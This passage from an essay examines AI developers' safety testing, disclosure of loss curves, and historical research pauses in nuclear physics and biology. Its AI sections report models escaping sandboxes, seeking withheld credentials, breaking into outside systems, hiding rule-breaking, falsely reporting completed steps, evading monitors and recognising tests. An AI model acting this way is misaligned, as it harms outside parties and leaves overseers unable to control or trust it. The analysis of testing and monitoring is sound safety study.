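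OpenAI didn't publish how much computing each model used, which Raschka wanted to see because it would have shown whether the gains came from better methods or larger runs. Rivals also can't test their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they can't compare their results with those on the chart. The losses don't measure reinforcement learning, so a competitor who looked only at them would miss any improvement it brought. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability.

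Two days later METR published an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model, and found that the trend broke in February 2026. Log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year before then, and afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

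OpenAI would take about two years and nine months to go from 0.76 to 0.7, where Pachocki's window for transformative new abilities begins, at the old rate, and less than five months at the new one. A regulator who believed the new rate would want to act soon, but OpenAI couldn't inform regulators without also informing rivals, who might decide to hurry if they believed it too.

The new rate may not last, and the break may be less sharp than it looks. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also be a problem.

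gw has a simpler explanation for the break and criticises METR for omitting it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a new base model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The company could then quickly train larger models with computing power it already had. On this account much of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up, and it should slow down once the backlog is gone. Rivals who rushed to match the new rate would be reacting to a one-off.

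Another complication is that broader measures of capability don't show the same break. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use the extra text they can write while working on a task. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

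The clearest reaction from a rival so far has been more disclosure. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and described this as "responding in kind". The chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Outsiders therefore learned something about the gap between internal and public models at two companies in two weeks, which is what advocates of early publicity want.

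Anthropic still announced its six-week delay eight days after OpenAI's release. Two weeks is too short to tell whether anyone has sped up, and a company that did so because of the chart probably wouldn't announce it.

Whether publishing was worthwhile depends partly on whether the limits that Pachocki wants would slow anyone down. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on perplexity but think companies would go on discovering better training methods that they weren't allowed to use on their largest models. These methods could leak or be stolen, and would then speed up everyone else. A company that broke the limit could also catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well as the training runs.

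At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed another fact that may have helped rivals more than either company's curve. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much computing the company needs. Most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心. This helps lawmakers, because California's SB 53 uses the same number to decide which developers it covers. It would also encourage a company that had assumed it couldn't afford to compete, much as the Columbia group's graphite measurement would have encouraged Bothe.

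## Do safety checks find the dangers in time?

In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, competition causes disasters by making the winner less careful. In practice, this only matters if the checks that a company skips or shortens would have found something. AI companies now test models during training, before internal use and before release, and what they have published shows some of what these tests caught and missed. Nuclear physicists had to make a similar safety check before they had anything to test.

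### Two nuclear calculations

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy and heat more air, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's estimate and concluded that such a reaction was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The US had already exploded five atomic bombs by then, so only the earlier calculations could have stopped the project.

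A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation as they pass atomic nuclei, and much of that radiation escapes. Konopinski and colleagues divided the energy lost by the energy gained and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire goes out. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than seemed plausible, and the safety factor still fell only to about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. That is roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb.

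A margin of 1.6 is small, so the main reassurance was that no planned bomb could get anywhere near that temperature. Konopinski and colleagues still recommended more work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. The source of that number is unclear, since LA-602 contains a ratio of energies and no probability. The ratio also doesn't measure how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

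Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to include that possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a billion if a safety argument is sound, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the risk is one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible error. A more precise calculation would hardly change this total, but having a second team check the argument might.

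Los Alamos physicists made an error of this kind before the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected the hydrogen bomb to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, but it released as much as 15 million tons. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. They counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced a lot of extra tritium. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of the boat's 23 crew members died that September.

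The Castle Bravo physicists were wrong by a factor of 2.5 because they left out one reaction, so a safety margin on the reactions they had included would have helped little. Teller's group was in a better position because it could calculate how fast any fire in the air must lose energy. Nobody has a comparable law for AI models, so developers have to test a model to see what it does.

### How long companies test before release

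OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing and safety work that involved more than 50 outside experts. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that testers had discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to one of them.

OpenAI spent much less time testing GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the model's system card in August, nearly three months after the release.

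By the time of Criddle's report, some testers had only days with a new model. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, its equivalent of a system card.

In 2026 outside testers usually had a week or two with a model. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and let it read the model's reasoning. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed one member of staff. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later. System cards are less likely to be late now that California requires a report by the time of release.

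Companies have also become more willing to hold a model back. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), on 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures caught up. But delaying a release gives staff more time to test only if they don't have to move on to the next model.

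The number of days is a crude measure of a test's quality. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos Preview, one AI system tried to provoke the model in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 written scenarios, and another judged the results. Human testers in 2022 could not have done this in a week. Some tests still take a long time, including expert attempts to get help with biological weapons and trials that compare people working with and without the model. Anthropic ran these slower tests on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and relied on automated tests to show that the final version had similar abilities.

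### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready, including as an agent that could write and execute code on the company's systems. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw such rapid progress that for the first time it held a new model back from staff for 24 hours, to find out whether a misaligned model might damage the company from inside.

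During those 24 hours only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a second version in which researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, or would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities
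- a replay of a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, with monitoring of how the new model responded
- attempts by security experts to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they opened the model to wider use.

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes a model harder to supervise. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, or submitted proofs that it knew were wrong.

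Over the following weeks, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed computer and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on obscure public websites without being asked. Other versions searched for passwords and access keys that Anthropic had withheld, or published internal material by mistake. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test run, it also shut down everyone else's similar runs. In rare cases, the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

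Anthropic concluded that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks, not pursuing a hidden aim. It changed the training several times and saw none of the severe behaviour in the final version. But Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, and that the 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying behaviour.

Much of this is because the misbehaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. If the rate were one in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 2,300 sessions would have about a 21% chance of catching at least one case. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 sessions. Staff who ran a million sessions would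 see about 100 cases. An audit designed to provoke bad behaviour should do better, but only if its scenarios resemble the situations where it occurs.

Anthropic found that its safety checks didn't resemble real use closely enough. The worst incidents came during long tasks on networked computers, and a long session is hard to simulate convincingly with an automated tester. The review also had to keep the number of users small, but rare failures show up when many people use a model for different things. The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to focus on obvious failures.

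The company still thought the review was worthwhile and said it would repeat it. It planned to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that technical problems would not use up the 24 hours, and to run more of them inside the tools that staff use. It could also have opened the model to staff in stages, much as it later did with Glasswing partners. Replaying old requests is probably the best way around the access problem, because it uses realistic tasks without letting the model act on live systems. But if the model takes a step that the earlier model did not, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

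Mythos Preview also shows how a model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model so far, but also probably its greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who leads clients up more dangerous climbs than a beginner would. Because the model was reliable, staff gave it harder tasks and supervised it less closely. A company that only measures how often a model misbehaves would miss this added risk.

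### Harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI paused much of its research in response. Even a thorough check just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Anthropic had similar trouble. After reporting an incident of its own, it described a second in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. In both incidents the testers had deliberately switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and in the institute's tests they had also deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the model: motivated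 reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

Testers have good reason to remove a model's safeguards, since an attacker might get past them. But removing them makes a capability test one of the riskiest times in a model's development, because a very capable model is running without safeguards before anyone knows what it can do. The company therefore has to check that it can contain the model before testing its capabilities. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain standards before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

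According to Fortune (2026), both companies traced their incidents partly to reinforcement learning. If a training task accidentally rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat and may do so elsewhere. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff checked the training tasks for such flaws and fixed many of them. Anthropic admits in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had not measured how well this process worked and that it knew some faulty tasks had got through.

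A public warning came three months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card, published in April, that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training and downloaded data that made its task easier. It tried this in about one in 2,000 training episodes and succeeded in about one in 10,000. At that rate, a run of 10 million episodes would contain about 1,000 successes. In every case that Anthropic saw, the model used its access only to complete the task.

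Anthropic's check had therefore found a mild version of the danger in time for other developers to learn from it. OpenAI may well have seen similar behaviour in its own models. The companies knew that agents could break out of training environments to get a better score, but had not made those environments secure enough for agents that were good at hacking. They failed mainly in acting on a small sign of the danger, rather than in detecting it. A company could avoid this by deciding in advance to stop similar runs after any successful escape, however harmless, until it has fixed the hole.

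### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July, including one it called Model 2, which was stronger than any it had released. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low and went on developing models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an analyst who found it notable that Anthropic had not committed to an internal pause while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra.

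The part on misalignment is a chain of claims, much like a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't hide strong abilities, and that the faults it knows about would do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects all its behaviour. If a model did have one, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

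The argument depends mostly on the claim that the model has no hidden fault. To use invented figures, if the chance of a hidden fault is 2% and safeguards would prevent a catastrophe 60% of the time, the remaining risk is 0.8%, but if the chance is really 10%, the remaining risk is 4%. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour into a model, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It says each of these shows only that a hidden fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that was good at hiding its faults might get past several of them at once, and Anthropic lists such concealment among the report's limitations.

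Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In June, it had corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Because Anthropic itself can mix up neighbouring ratings, the scale is of little use to readers unless they also know which rating would make the company stop.

The report also revealed a serious failure in a safeguard. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in its conversations with contractors who give feedback on models, a total of 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic had not noticed this when it assessed the risk in February, and it later downgraded that verdict. As in the Castle Bravo calculation, the mistake was in something people had taken for granted. The February assessment might have been reasonable if the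 filters had been running everywhere, but nobody had checked that they were.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic reported, but was surprised that the company disclosed them. Companies that publish less may have had similar failures, so it would be unfair to call Anthropic the most careless because its mistakes are the best known.

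METR examined the report twice. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They saw the internal version of the report but not the data behind it, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

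METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should be crossed well before the danger arrives. METR also criticised Anthropic's public report for giving readers too little reason to think the threshold might have been crossed.

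In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters if a company's policy treats a doubling as a warning.

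METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had made a more basic complaint about the previous report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report (METR, 2026). METR's reviews therefore seem to improve the reports, but usually after Anthropic has already acted on those reports.

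METR gave its verdict on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in November, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months. By the time outsiders learned that a warning might have been due in July, the models in question were no longer the newest. A halt then would have come too late to stop Anthropic from using those models to develop the next ones.

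### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it can't. If a model fails a hard task even though the testers made a proper effort to help it succeed, the failure suggests a limit on its abilities. If it succeeds, the testers learn only that the limit is higher. Once a model gets nearly everything right, as Astra did when it scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test can no longer distinguish it from a much stronger model.

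Outside testers have the same problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. This conclusion may well have been right, but it depended more on expert judgement than on the score.

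Safety tests can also miss dangers if testers use too little computing. When outside groups tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, its results kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could write. It failed to break into one simulated industrial system within that limit, but it might have succeeded with a higher one. An attacker who spends more than the testers did may therefore get more capability from the model than the system card describes.

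Anthropic says Mythos Preview did so well on many of its clearest tests that the company had to look at other evidence, such as whether its models were improving faster than the earlier trend. That evidence is noisy and only shows a change after it has happened. Staff can also report what the model does well and badly, but their impressions are subjective. According to Axios, in August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating for automated research nevertheless stayed at "low".

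Safety checks can also miss dangers if a model recognises a test, because it may behave well only while it thinks it is being watched. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It often didn't mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough for the tests to remain informative.

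That seems reasonable if the model is equally likely to suspect a test in every scenario. If it always behaved well when suspicious and misbehaved at its usual rate otherwise, testers would measure 71% of the true rate, a fairly small error. But a scenario in which the model could steal its own weights probably looks more like a test than a request to fix a web page does. If the model recognises nearly all the most dramatic scenarios as tests, the results will reveal less about its most serious misbehaviour than about the rest.

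Researchers can suppress the internal signals linked to a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether it then behaves worse, as Anthropic's team did during the 24-hour review. This helps, but they can't be sure they have found all the relevant signals. Monitoring real work is better in one respect, because a model can't easily dismiss a genuine task as a test, but any harm it does is then real.

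### What a passed check can show

Passing a safety check is more reassuring if the check was likely to catch the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. If the model passes tests that would catch the fault 80% of the time, that chance falls to about 2%. If the tests would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. Companies usually publish that a model passed, but seldom publish an estimate of how often their tests would catch a faulty one. They could estimate this by secretly training faults into a model and asking the testers to find them, though planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

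Developers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety policies, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies concentrated on known categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All the companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company with those gaps could pass every test it had planned and still miss a danger it hadn't anticipated.

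A passed check is good evidence for a small next step, such as letting a few dozen monitored staff use the snapshot the company tested. It is weaker evidence for letting thousands of agents run for days, and weaker still for training a successor with the model's help, because those uses create situations the tests didn't cover. A failed check is usually more informative than a passed one. One confirmed escape proves that a model can escape, but a thousand sessions without one only suggest that escapes are rare in that setting.

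As tests become less able to rule out dangers, the outcome depends more on what a company does when it is unsure. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of the work because it was uncertain about Astra. In the same month, Anthropic became less sure that its models were not dramatically speeding up its research, but kept the risk rating at "low". Each decision may have been sensible for the risk in question. But a company that stops only when it finds clear evidence of danger will become less likely to stop as models get stronger, because the tests will give clear answers less often.

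## Could earlier scientific projects be halted after a strong result?

Scientists in other fields have also had to decide whether to continue after an impressive result when the evidence of danger was unclear. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs never stopped. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and some research on bird flu in 2012. In 2024 a group of scientists asked their colleagues not to build "mirror" bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make.

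| Project | Who knew of the result | When someone raised the safety question | Who could stop the work | How long it stopped | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Cleared officials and scientists, and Soviet spies | Before the first test | The US president | It didn't | – |
| Recombinant DNA | Anyone who read the journals | Within months of the key experiments | The researchers, later their funders | About 7 months | Agreed safety rules |
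| H5N1 bird flu | A conference audience, then journals, officials and the press | After the experiments had succeeded | The researchers and the governments funding them | 1 year, then over 3 years for some US funding | New rules and a review process |
| Mirror bacteria | No result exists yet | Probably a decade or more before anyone could make them | Researchers and funders | Open-ended, from 2024 | No agreed end |

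### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. According to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as the US moved from research to production. In June, Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project, and the warning also helped his case for speeding up his own. At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave the work a low priority.

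By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic project was not making progress toward a bomb. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while there were still reports that Germany had enough raw material. By June, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was speaking to members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense.

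In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, found documents in Strasbourg showing how far behind the Germans were in developing an atomic bomb. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no such weapon and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Years later he called the evidence irrefutable and noted that it came eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and Wellerstein thinks Groves wasn't fully convinced until the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists in spring 1945.

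Groves wanted proof that Germany had no secret bomb project. Spies can rarely supply such proof, because failing to find a project doesn't show that there isn't one. The doubt also suited him, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything. In his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield compared this with AI and warned AI developers that they too might wrongly believe they are in a race. The warning applies less well to today's US companies, which can see one another's products, than to secret projects abroad.

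Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left the project when the German threat faded. He had joined to stop a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, also describes him as leaving on moral grounds, though historians have discussed other possible motives.

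Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

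Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the work, partly because hardly anyone knew why he had left, so it couldn't serve as a warning to his colleagues. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was invented, and the head of intelligence admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

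### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Other scientists tried to change how the government would use the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic energy, concluded that the US should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Compton told the scientists at his Chicago laboratory, and seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply within days.

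Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), who had helped to build the atomic bomb, recommended in *The Franck Report* that the US first show it to the world in an uninhabited place. They expected that other countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years, and feared that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. They also considered keeping the bomb secret. If an arms race was unavoidable, they argued, the US would do better to let others enter it "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that the bomb worked. This is an early version of the argument that publicising a strong result speeds up rivals.

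Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, according to La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. Four days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice.

Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American project, drafted a petition to President Harry Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. To win more support, Szilard then narrowed the request. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked only that the US not use the bomb until it had published its terms and Japan had refused them. This version is dated 17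 July, the day after the first test, and has 70 signatures, including Szilard's.

Truman never saw Szilard's petition. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that Groves held it until August, when Stimson and Truman were still in Europe, and that Stimson's assistant filed it as "Secret". The US bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

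Neither document asked the government to stop building bombs, and few of the scientists wanted it to give up the bomb. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of them that July, only 2% chose to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance for Japan to surrender.

Secrecy also meant that the critics' objections had to go through officials who wanted the project to succeed. The critics could not tell the press, and very few members of Congress knew about the bomb. Even Truman got his first full briefing only on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

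### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed an easy way to make bacteria copy foreign genes. Scientists who heard about this at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead the work.

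Berg met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where this did not already occur naturally
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

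For a broader class of experiments, which put other animal DNA into bacteria, the letter's signatories asked only for caution. Most work could therefore continue. Cohen and Boyer, who were best placed to do the experiments, were among the 11 signatories who promised to wait.

Time's *Doomsday* compared biologists' 1974 appeal for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments with physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to keep fission research out of the journals. The moratorium drew protests, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The biologists had some advantages over the physicists. There was no war on, they made their appeal publicly, and they asked people to wait only until a conference rather than indefinitely.

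The conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, brought together about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists recommended ending the moratorium for most experiments and matching precautions to the estimated risk. A laboratory could contain dangerous organisms physically, with sealed cabinets and controlled air pressure, or biologically, by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They still advised against the riskiest work, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

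The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

Because the researchers had raised the question in public, outsiders could take part in the decision, which the secrecy of the Manhattan Project had made impossible. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local residents studied them. The panel decided that the work could go ahead with extra precautions, and the city lifted its ban in February 1977.

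Commercial rewards soon put the rules under strain. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and several laboratories raced to get bacteria to make insulin. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists at Asilomar had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies that put commercial considerations first.

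Berg was writing about biology, but his point limits what advocates of an AI pause can conclude from this case. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and said that society had paused other dangerous technologies and could do so again. Its footnoted examples were human cloning and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or transmissible. Katja Grace made a similar argument in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and included early recombinant DNA research among her examples. These cases show that scientists sometimes hold back from valuable work, but they are less useful for predicting what a company would do if stopping meant losing its main source of income.

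### The H5N1 flu experiments

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined an altered H5N1 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

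Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta that September, and both teams had sent papers to journals, before the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the details of the mutations. The board could not enforce this advice, and the viruses already existed.

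On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and let governments discuss its risks, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

The board changed its mind about publication at the end of March. It now had revised papers, which made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It had also heard that the details might help health workers notice dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The government had found no workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and, by 12 to 6, Fouchier's. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been designed to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science*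 published Fouchier's in June.

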